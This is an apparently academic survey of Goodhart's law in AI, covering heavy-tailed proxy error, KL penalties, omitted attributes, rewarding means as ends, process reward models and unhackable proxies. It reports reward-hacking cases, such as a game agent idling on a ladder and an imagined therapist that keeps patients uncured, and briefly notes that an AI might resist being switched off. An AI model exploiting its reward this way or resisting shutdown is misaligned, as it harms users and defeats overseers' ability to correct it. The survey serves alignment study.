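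El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system that asks a user after each item whether the next should have more or less of some quality. The user's answers drift towards whatever they have already seen. The simulated algorithms differ only in how far they adjust after each answer. The proxy is an estimate of the user's satisfaction that understates this drift. Proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 algorithms, the one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, whereas the highest true score is 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence that the same thing happens in practice, and the numbers depend on the invented user. The simulation does show that one wrong assumption about how people change can be enough to make selecting on a highly correlated proxy produce a poor result.

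*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and sorts the outcomes mainly by what happens to true value.

| Regime | True value under ever stronger selection | Condition in the cases studied |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it | Independent error with a light tail; true value with a heavy tail |
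| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although the correlation falls to zero | Normal true value and error, dependent or not, with more variance in true value |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Independent error with a heavy tail; true value with a light tail |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger for worse options |

In the 2024 paper, "strong" describes a proxy that helps at first and then loses all its gains. In the 2025 paper, that case is only "weak", and "strong" means that true value falls to its minimum.

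The benign case depends on its variance condition. If true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the share of a proxy gain that is real is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −1/4, so each point gained on the proxy lowers true value by a quarter of a point. But an ordinary test would expose such a proxy, because its correlation with true value is negative even before selection.

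The strong regime rests on a single constructed example, in which true value is never below 0 and the error tends to be larger when true value is lower. The average true value of options scoring above a threshold m then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now stands for how steeply the error's power law falls. Doubling the threshold divides average true value by 4 if b is 3, and by 8 if b is 4. A lighter tail (a larger b) makes true value fall faster, the opposite of what happens with independent errors, because an extreme error must then come from an even worse option.

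### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a trained model near the reference model, where the reward model is fairly accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error. If the rewards of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

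Their proof constructs such a model by picking a very high reward t and making answers that score above t occur with probability c/t, while leaving the model otherwise unchanged. These rare answers add at least about c to the average reward. If p is their probability under the reference model, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t)/p). When the reward has a heavy tail, p is large enough that this divergence approaches zero as t grows.

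If the probability of a reward above t falls as 1/t³, a model can raise its average reward by 10 points by occasionally giving answers with extreme rewards. With t = 1,000, it gives such an answer 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it gives such an answer once in every 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

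A model this close to the reference model behaves almost identically to it nearly all the time. So if true value is light-tailed, average true value hardly changes, and almost all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although their proof shows that true value ends up no better than the reference model's, which need not be a catastrophe.

The KL penalty can work if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value also has no upper bound, it rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues find a similar difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error when a system picks answers that score above a threshold, so the weakness is not specific to KL divergence.

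The proof shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to rise together, which could still improve true value. They worry more about developers capping the KL divergence or adjusting the penalty to hold it at a target. If a model already earns a huge reward from rare exploits, it can free up some of its fixed KL budget either by producing fewer exploits or by letting its ordinary answers get worse. Letting ordinary answers get worse reduces reward far less, so the researchers expect true value to end up near its starting point.

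To see whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts by a chat model. The rewards were roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores for random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. A chat model that used the best text they found in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

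This is moderate evidence against heavy tails in those two models. Kwa and colleagues measured the reward rather than the error, though they think light-tailed rewards strongly indicate light-tailed errors. They could not search all the possible strings, which number more than 10^2000, and larger reward models may behave differently.

The finding does not explain why true value falls under heavy optimisation in experiments with other reward models, because light-tailed independent errors cannot cause such a fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, since text that exploits a reward model may also be bad.

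Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value stops rising with the proxy score, even though true value and error both have light tails, because the error depends on true value. Suppose true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores options exactly if they are more than 1 point from the average, and gives the rest a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true value, but very high scores come mostly from middling options with lucky errors, so average true value levels off as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, the top of the middling range. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result for dependent errors, which they proved only for jointly normal true value and error, therefore does not extend to every light-tailed case.

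### Whether harm is the default

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong regime, in which further optimisation lowers true value, is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. It adds that developers need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

Their argument starts from the claim that some error is inevitable. Reward functions have gaps, and even a perfect� objective will not be satisfied exactly, because a model has finite capacity, learns from finite data and trains for a finite time. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that some error exists. A proxy with small, light-tailed, independent errors would still be safe to optimise.

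Maier and colleagues then rely on the theorems about tails, which El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka proved for particular families of distributions. Applying these theorems to real systems requires the error to have a heavier tail than true value, which Maier and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They reason that a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and that the error can grow along any of them. But a large number of dimensions does not by itself produce a heavy tail, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a bell curve.

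Feedback loops are a better reason to expect heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that a deployed recommender changes the users who supply its later data, and that such loops can generate power laws. They also observe that if scores have a ceiling but outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, the largest errors occur in the worst outcomes. They call this discussion somewhat speculative. Also, selection favours a terrible outcome only if it scores near the top. Maier and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the error's tail directly, because nobody can write down true value.

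Even heavy-tailed errors would not support everything Maier and colleagues conclude. They warn of behaviour that becomes progressively opposed to what developers intended, but if errors are independent of true value, true value falls only to the average of the unselected options. For it to fall further, worse options must have larger errors. That may well be common, since a system that puts effort into exploiting its score has less to put into the task, and the exploit may itself do harm. But this is a claim about how AI systems behave, which the theorems do not prove.

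Their point about the turning point is stronger, as the one-in-a-thousand example illustrates. Developers can still have people judge samples as optimisation pressure rises, and stop when the judgements get worse. This works if people can recognise the harm and reverse it. Where they can't, there is a case for limiting optimisation even if the harmful regime is not the default. A developer who doesn't know which regime applies could lose far more by passing the peak than by stopping a little before it. One way to limit optimisation is to use a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions.

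## Goals that omit something or reward the means

Statistical models of Goodhart's law treat a proxy's error as random, but many real errors have a more definite cause. A designer may leave out something that people value, or may reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. In models of both mistakes, a system that pursues the faulty goal far enough can leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

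### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world in which people care about several attributes and the proxy mentions only some of them. They assume the following:

- True value rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. Each state of the world has a cost, which also rises with every attribute, and only states within a fixed budget are possible.
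- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could score higher by reducing a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest values may be acceptable and the missing attributes may matter little.

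Their main theorem gives a condition under which leaving out an attribute is disastrous. For every level of true value, however low, the set of states that are within the budget and at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that continuing to change the world in any one direction will eventually either exceed the budget or reduce true value below that level. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below a given level, provided that the lowest possible value of a missing attribute is low enough.

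The proof starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, which exists by compactness. From there the system can again trade some of an attribute the proxy omits for more of one it includes, if the floor allows it. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so a system that maximises the proxy must end up in an unacceptable one. The argument doesn't depend on how the system searches, so a different algorithm would not help if it still maximised the proxy.

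Such a general result also requires compactness. Suppose two attributes take the same resources to increase, people value the second twice as much, and the proxy counts only the second. Every trade of the first for the second then benefits people, however far the system goes.

### A town that runs out of water

Suppose a system manages a town's budget of 3 units, and the residents value health care (a), housing (b) and clean water (c). True value is ln a + ln b + ln c, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and value falls without limit as the amount of any good approaches zero. The designer forgot water, so the proxy is ln a + ln b. The town starts with 0.5 units of each good and 1.5 units unspent.

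| State | a and b, each | c | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 | −2.08 |
| Unspent units go to a and b | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| System drains c to 0.03 | 1.485 | 0.03 | 0.79 | −2.72 |
| Limit as c approaches 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.81 | falls without limit |

Spending the unused units raises both the proxy and true value. Once they are gone, the system can raise the proxy only by taking from the water supply. Even the first small transfer does harm, because water is then worth 2 per unit at the margin, while health care and housing are worth 0.8. When water has fallen to about 0.058, the town is worse off than at the start. Taking the last 0.03 units of water adds only 0.02 to the proxy and lowers true value more than all the earlier transfers combined.

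The best division gives one unit to each and has a true value of 0. Its proxy score is also 0, which is lower than the score of either state the system passes through after the start.

### What the result depends on

The system takes the water because water shares a limited budget with health care and housing. If the water came from a separate source that could not be used for houses, the system would gain nothing by draining it. With a shared budget of 300 units instead of 3, water would have to fall to about six millionths of a unit before the town was worse off than at the start, but a system that never stopped raising the proxy would still reach that point. A proxy that stopped rising once the town had enough health care and housing would protect the town better than a larger budget.

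The unlimited loss also requires that nothing stops the decline. If the pipes guaranteed the town at least 0.1 units of water, the system would finish with a true value of −1.56. That is worse than the −0.25 it reached along the way, but better than the −2.08 it started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration has a limit of this kind. They model a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, true value rises at first and ends below its starting level. But the highest possible true value is 20, and maximising the sum of only two attributes gives about 14.1, with the other two at 0. Pushing those two below 0 would leave less of the 100 for the attributes in the proxy, because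 their squares would grow.

The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low, and they may not be. In one of his examples, optimising the same proxy moves people to a true value of about 4.25, whether they start at 6 or at 4.

It is too strong because compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still do harm in such a world. In the town example, multiplying the three amounts instead of adding their logarithms ranks every outcome the same way but gives a true value that cannot fall below 0. On this scale, the town's value rises from 0.125 to 0.78 and then falls to 0.07. The theorem no longer applies, but the system does the same thing to the water supply.

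Neth therefore proposes two other conditions, which can hold even when the loss is limited. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state that is best for people, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then never produces the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now. With 0.1 units of water guaranteed, the town meets Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance.

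Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the model already guarantees that attributes missing from the goal fall to their minimum values. It is still useful because it turns an abstract property of sets into something people can judge. They can ask whether there is anything unmeasured that they would refuse to give up entirely, whatever they got in return. Most measures of a good life probably omit something like this.

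Neth also points out that many proxies omit nothing. Some cover every attribute in a simplified form, for instance by adding them up without knowing how much each one matters. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a restaurant agent trained to value meals served and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely. Neth counts it as a limitation that the model of missing attributes does not cover such cases, but the model can cover a proxy that merely correlates with what people want, such as citation counts for good research. The result about floors requires only that the proxy rise with the things it measures, and it helps explain why such correlations break down. A system that maximises citations will take resources from research quality if it can.

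The result is milder if a system can neglect things but not drain them. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider a system that divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. Its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the true objective. They prove that the system puts too little effort into the unevaluated aspects, and that total quality is lower than it could have been.

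The loss from an evaluation that omits something can be modest. Suppose quality in each of three equally important areas is the square root of the effort spent there, and the evaluation covers only two of them. A system guided 90% by the evaluation and 10% by the true objective would achieve about 86% of the best possible total quality. Even a system that ignored the third area would achieve 82%.

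Wang and Huang add that evaluations cover a shrinking share of what matters as systems gain tools, because the number of pairs that might interact badly rises from 45 with 10 tools to 4,950 with 100. They conclude that the distortion keeps growing, but this does not follow from their main result, which proves only that a distortion exists, not that it increases as coverage falls.

### Leaving the rest alone, or revising the proxy

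Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The town's system would then spend the unused units, leave the water at 0.5 and stop with a true value of −0.25. Under this rule, any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly.

The system has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising any large change to the world, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why that can be the wrong instruction, using the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and finds a vase in its path. Usually it should go around. But if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will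 hinder their recovery. A human worker could usually tell these situations apart, but the robot's reward treats them all alike. Penalising change also preserves whatever was already wrong, so the town's water shortage would continue.

The other remedy is to let people check the state of the world at regular intervals, then give the system a new proxy or switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the system can gain a tiny amount of the proxy by destroying a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it never wastes resources. True value then rises as long as people include in each proxy the attributes with the highest *sensitivity* (the true value gained per unit of budget spent on them) and the system does not move far before the next revision.

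In the town, health care and housing each have a sensitivity of 0.8 once the unused units are gone, and water has a sensitivity of 2, so water should now be added to the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best state if true value has diminishing returns and costs do not. At each revision, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else fixed. The town's system would first even out water and health care at 0.875 each, which raises true value from −0.25 to −0.04. Evening out housing with one of them raises it to −0.01, and further rounds bring it towards 0.

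Both versions require that the system change the world slowly enough for people to react and that it not interfere with their revisions. They also require a lot of knowledge. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its importance in each new situation. People who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

Neth suggests a less demanding version, which he calls chill optimisation. People use the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and try to build a better one. They need only a sense of whether life is improving, but even this can be hard to judge, because harm may appear years later or a natural disaster may make a good policy look bad. An AI system might also resist being switched off, although Neth thinks this problem is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

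Economists have another remedy for human workers, which is to weaken the reward for whatever is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's argument for paying teachers a fixed salary, so that they do not neglect teaching creative problem-solving to prepare students for tests. Similarly, a designer might reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed, because considerate driving is much harder to reward.

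### A dilemma for decision theory

Neth extends his argument beyond AI to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. The theory advises people to maximise a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for them. A function that captured everything they value would be too complicated to write down. A narrow one, such as income, is easy to write down, but maximising it eventually does harm under the conditions he describes. Neth therefore asks how anyone could apply the theory.

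Neth argues that the axioms of decision theory give too little guidance, because an AI system could obey all of them and still kill everyone. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Neth is answering a possible objection from decision theorists that nobody needs to write down a utility function, because people whose preferences obey the axioms already act as if they were maximising one.

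Neth concludes that making decisions by maximising some function is often self-defeating in the long run, and he applies this to cost–benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. This goes further than his results support, because they show where optimisation ends up if it continues but don't show how soon it gets there. A government that uses cost–benefit analysis to choose between two bridges applies very little optimisation pressure. Neth accepts that proxies often improve matters in the short run, so his argument is better evidence against maximising one fixed measure indefinitely than against using measures to make decisions.

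### Treating a means as an end

A goal can also fail because it rewards things that are only a means to what people value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that treats vegetables as valuable in themselves will cook more of them even in the second case.

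They use a three-state example to show how much damage such an error can do. In the ordinary state, the system receives no reward. If it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the ordinary state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1%. A system that always moves on completes a round in 102 steps on average, of which it spends 100 waiting in the ordinary state. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 5 for the intermediate state, a twentieth of what it gives for the goal.

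| Behaviour | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the ordinary state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The proxy still rewards the goal far more than the intermediate state. But reaching the goal sends the system back to a long wait, while the intermediate state gives a reward at every step. The system therefore stays there permanently, which is the worst possible outcome. With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state causes this. If ε were 10%, a round would take only 12 steps, moving on would yield a reward of 8.75 per step under the same proxy, and the system would behave as intended.

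Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. They distinguish a state's *reward*, which is what it is worth in itself, from its *value*, which also includes the reward it is likely to lead to. If a proxy mixes the two, however small the share of value, a system that maximises it stays in the intermediate state when M is large enough and ε is small enough. For example, if M is 200 and value makes up 1% of the mixture, the system gets stuck when ε is one in a thousand but not when it is one in fifty, so a slight confusion of means and ends is disastrous only when the goal is rarely within reach.

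The error can easily arise when a system learns its reward from human choices. People who compare two short clips of a system's behaviour usually prefer the one that leaves it in a better position, but the standard method assumes that they are judging only what happens within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and clips that show a single move from the same starting point, the method learns value instead of reward. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two. In the three-state example, a system trained on value as if it were reward can get stuck at any ε below 1, if M is large enough. M only has to exceed about 1.01 when ε is 1%, and about 2.33 when ε is 50%.

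In a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues describe, a system learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward model. To complete the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It stayed on the top rung instead, because it earned reward for being close to success and completing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer. A system that earns reward for each short success, and nothing once the patient is cured, could keep asking for only one minute indefinitely.

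The theorem covers only the three-state example, not these cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real reward models. The theorem still gives reason for caution about tasks in which success is rare or final and a promising intermediate position is easy to hold.

### Rewarding each step of an argument

Designers often reward intermediate steps because a system that gets no reward until it succeeds may learn very slowly. The boat in the racing game collected its points from targets that were supposed to guide it round the course. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add such rewards safely. The designer gives every state a score and rewards the system only for changes in the score, so the system loses whatever it gained if it goes back. Staying in one place or going in circles then earns nothing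 extra. This works when the designer knows which part of the reward is for intermediate steps, but a reward model learned from human choices does not separate that part from the reward for the goal itself.

Developers who train language models to solve mathematics problems have run into the same difficulty. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which gives more frequent feedback than checking only the final answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three models this way and found that adding up the step scores made training collapse almost at once. Steps spent thinking about the problem tended to score well, while steps spent trying to solve it could contain mistakes, so training favoured thinking without ever solving anything.

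Cheng and colleagues scored each solution by its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores, so that a model could not make up for a mistake by adding more good steps. Models trained this way performed about as well as models trained by checking final answers, in less than a third of the training steps. Models could still exploit the scores, and adding a small share of final-answer checks improved the results further.

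*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model rewarded for the quality of its critiques learned to repeat the same critique. Its process reward rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that step rewards rose quickly as answers became repetitive and less accurate, and that tying each step's reward to the final result prevented this. This fix suits mathematics, where a program can check the result within seconds. It would be much harder to apply to the therapist, whose final result is whether a patient stays well for years.

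## How close a goal must be to what people value

A proxy that is at most slightly wrong about every outcome is much safer than one that is badly wrong about some, such as a proxy that ignores a town's water supply or keeps rewarding a therapist whose patient never quite recovers. If a proxy's score never differs from true value by more than a small amount, ε, a system that picks the highest-scoring outcome loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best outcome available.

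1. u(y) ≥ p(y) − ε, because the proxy overrates y by at most ε.
2. p(y) ≥ p(x), because y has the highest score.
3. p(x) ≥ u(x) − ε, because the proxy underrates x by at most ε.

Together these give u(y) ≥ u(x) − 2ε. If true value runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy is always within 0.01 of it, the loss is at most 0.02, however hard the system optimises.

The proof doesn't need the full assumption, only that the proxy doesn't overrate anything by much and scores at least one excellent outcome about right. It can underrate everything else. A single large overestimate can remove the protection. In the earlier example with one bad option in a thousand, the proxy overrated that option by 3, so the bound allows a loss of 6, which is more than the whole range of true values.

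Whether an error is small also depends on how much reward the system can earn. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that some research on robust reinforcement learning considers proxies whose reward differs from the true reward by at most a constant. In the three-state example where a system gets stuck one step short of its goal, that constant was 6, but the best behaviour earned less than 1 per step, so the error was large enough to ruin the result.

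### Forgetting one value in a hundred

The forum post *On the fragility of values* uses a toy model to compare two mistakes that look equally minor. In the model, people value a hundred things, such as friendship, love and autonomy. Each has a score, and true value is the lowest of the hundred. In one mistake, the designer forgets autonomy, so the proxy (the goal given to the system) is the lowest of the other 99 scores. A system could raise those 99 scores to 50 and leave autonomy at 0, which would make the proxy 50 and true value 0.

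Now suppose the designer remembers all hundred, but the goal also contains an unwanted term that adds between 0 and 1 to the score. This term can make up for a loss of at most one unit of true value, so the system ends within one unit of the best possible result. (This is the 2ε bound again. Subtracting 0.5 from the unwanted term changes none of the system's choices and leaves an error of at most 0.5.)

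Each mistake changes one term out of about a hundred, but the first can move a score by 50 and the second by at most 1. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone is defining them and fairly robust once they are fully defined. This robustness is of limited help to designers, because their task is to define the values.

Commenters on the post objected that a system may produce things it does not aim for. If people want autonomy mainly because it helps them get other things, a system that provides those things might provide autonomy too. The post's author replied that this is rare, and gave the example that industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules that could exist. Another commenter thought the minimum score was a poor model of human values, because a change that multiplies 99 scores by a thousand can count as worse if it slightly lowers the remaining one.

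### Three tests that a catastrophic proxy can pass

Nobody can check that a proxy is within ε of true value in every possible state of the world. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista, Harwood and Faustino ask whether a proxy could still be catastrophic after passing weaker tests that developers might apply before they release a system.

The paper defines an *optimiser* as a rule that takes a goal, a starting probability for each state of the world and a level of optimising power, k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the expected score on the goal never falls. As k grows without limit, the probability of reaching a state that scores within any given margin of the maximum, however small, approaches 1. For example, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescales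 the results to add up to 1.

A proxy is *catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation drives expected true value to its lowest possible level. This must happen under every optimiser, not just most, and from every starting distribution that gives every state some chance. Cross and colleagues also define a partial version, in which true value ends at or below some chosen level.

Their simplest test applies to a world with a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. A proxy passes if its scores differ from the true values in no more than a set share of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, so that every true value is below 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass as soon as the test allows one wrong score. It only has to give the worst state a score of 1, so that it ranks highest, and score all the others correctly.

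Their example is a system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If all four settings are equally likely at the start, expected true value is 0.50. With a Boltzmann optimiser at k = 10, expected true value drops to 0.26 and the probability of the crash is 70%. At k = 50, that probability is over 99%.

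Two railway switches have only four settings, so a tester would notice at once if a proxy rated the worst one highest. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 20 switches have 1,048,576. A proxy that is right about 99.9999% of these can still rate the worst one highest, and a tester who checked 10,000 at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Railway engineers build interlocking that blocks every conflicting route instead of relying on this kind of testing. Interlocking rules out a whole class of dangerous settings at once, which is possible because the engineers can say what makes a setting dangerous.

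The test can be looser if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then rate every perfect state too low and the worst state too high, since otherwise an optimiser might choose a perfect state. If 10,000 of the million or so settings were perfect, and true value took at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy would need 10,001 errors, or about 1% of the settings. Having fewer errors does not guarantee a good outcome, however, because a proxy with one error could rate the worst setting equal to the 10,000 perfect ones, and some optimisers would choose the worst one.

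The second test concerns a continuous world, such as all the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True value and the proxy are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. The proxy passes if the chance of an error larger than some tolerance at a randomly sampled point is below a set limit. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small the tolerance and the limit. They start with true value and trim its highest and lowest scores slightly. Then they add a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the worst state, and a matching dip elsewhere so that the proxy still reaches 0. If the spike is narrow enough, random sampling will almost never land on it, but a powerful optimiser will end up there.

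The construction relies on spikes that can be as steep as necessary. Suppose instead that neither function can change by more than 10 per unit of distance, in a world one unit wide. A catastrophic proxy is wrong by the full range of 1 at its highest point, so its error would exceed 0.1 for at least 0.045 units in every direction. On a line, this covers up to 9% of the world, so even a rough test would detect it. In ten dimensions, the same radius covers less than one ten-trillionth of the volume. Describing the position of every atom in a box takes far more than ten dimensions, so a limit on steepness helps little in practice.

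The third test requires the proxy to rise with every attribute people care about, which rules out proxies that omit one. The proxy can then err only in how it trades one attribute against another. A strong optimiser of any such proxy ends up on the frontier of possible states, where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, true value ends at the lowest level found on that frontier.

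In their restaurant example, a fixed budget pays for a few good meals or many poor ones. Suppose true value is the number of meals plus twice customer satisfaction, and the proxy gives satisfaction some other weight. How much true value is lost by optimising the proxy depends on the shape of the frontier between meals and satisfaction. The table compares a quarter-circle of radius 10 with a straight line on which meals and satisfaction add up to 10.

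| Proxy's weight on satisfaction | True value, curved frontier | True value, straight frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 22.4 | 20 |
| 1.01 | 21.2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 21.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 10 |

On the curved frontier, halving the correct weight reduces true value by only about 5%. On the straight one, true value drops by half when the weight falls from just above 1 to just below it, because the system switches from maximising only satisfaction to maximising only the number of meals. The lowest-valued point on either frontier is all meals and no satisfaction, which is worth 10. That is bad, but a restaurant that produced neither would be worth 0, so no proxy that passes this test is fully catastrophic here. Full catastrophe requires an oddly shaped set of possible states, such as a diamond with a corner that is both on the frontier and the worst possible state. If the attributes did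 not compete and the system could maximise them all at once, every proxy that passed the test would lead to the best state.

### Whether training would produce such a proxy

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only the existence of catastrophic proxies, and they call their spiked proxy not particularly natural. If a developer's training process almost never produced such spikes, passing the second test would still be good evidence of safety.

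The theorems also describe what happens as optimising power grows without limit, but a weak system may never find the state its proxy overrates. In the junction with 20 switches, a system that tried 1,000 settings at random and kept the best would choose the overrated one about once in a thousand runs.

Machine-learning models seem to favour simple functions, which might make a spiked proxy unlikely, since describing the spike takes extra information. A simplicity prior formalises this idea by halving a function's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. But the shortest description depends on the programming language. If the spike takes 200 extra bits to describe in one language, the accurate goal is 2^200 times as likely as the spiked one. Another language might have a one-word command for the spiked goal, making it more likely than the accurate one. Cross and colleagues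 point out that the choice of language can therefore make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small. To use this argument, researchers would need to know which functions a real training process treats as simple.

Simple errors can also be terrible. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, an earlier research statement from Dovetail, where Cross and colleagues work, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a goal, a tiny change to the description that produces the worst possible result. Any of the three tests would catch this error in an otherwise correct goal, because the reversed goal disagrees with true value almost everywhere. Small changes usually have small effects, according to the statement. Dovetail expected a non-trivial share of realistic approximations to be catastrophic under plausible optimisation and a non-trivial share to turn out well, but the theorems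 do not establish either share.

### Proxies that never misrank two behaviours

A designer could avoid all these problems with a proxy that never rewards a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if no switch from one policy (a rule for how to act) to another raises the proxy while lowering true value. A proxy meets this standard if it ranks all policies exactly as true value does, or if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The researchers ask whether any proxy between these two extremes also meets it.

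In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Giving every room the same weight is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone. In this example, simplifying the goal is safe when the ignored details combined matter less than any single detail it keeps.

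Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. For example, under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 and is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, the only unhackable proxies are the useless ones and those that rank policies exactly as true value does. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, in which each reward counts in proportion to how often the policy earns it. Unless two such sums rank all policies identically, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the system considers only policies that are close to the best.

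If a system has a finite list of policies to choose from, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from true value usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem behind this result, which fails if the policies differ only along a single line. The paper also considers a system with the right goal but wrong beliefs about what its actions will cause. When the system can adjust its behaviour freely, almost any such error leads it to rank some worse policy above a better one. Limiting the system to a finite list of policies does not generally prevent this.

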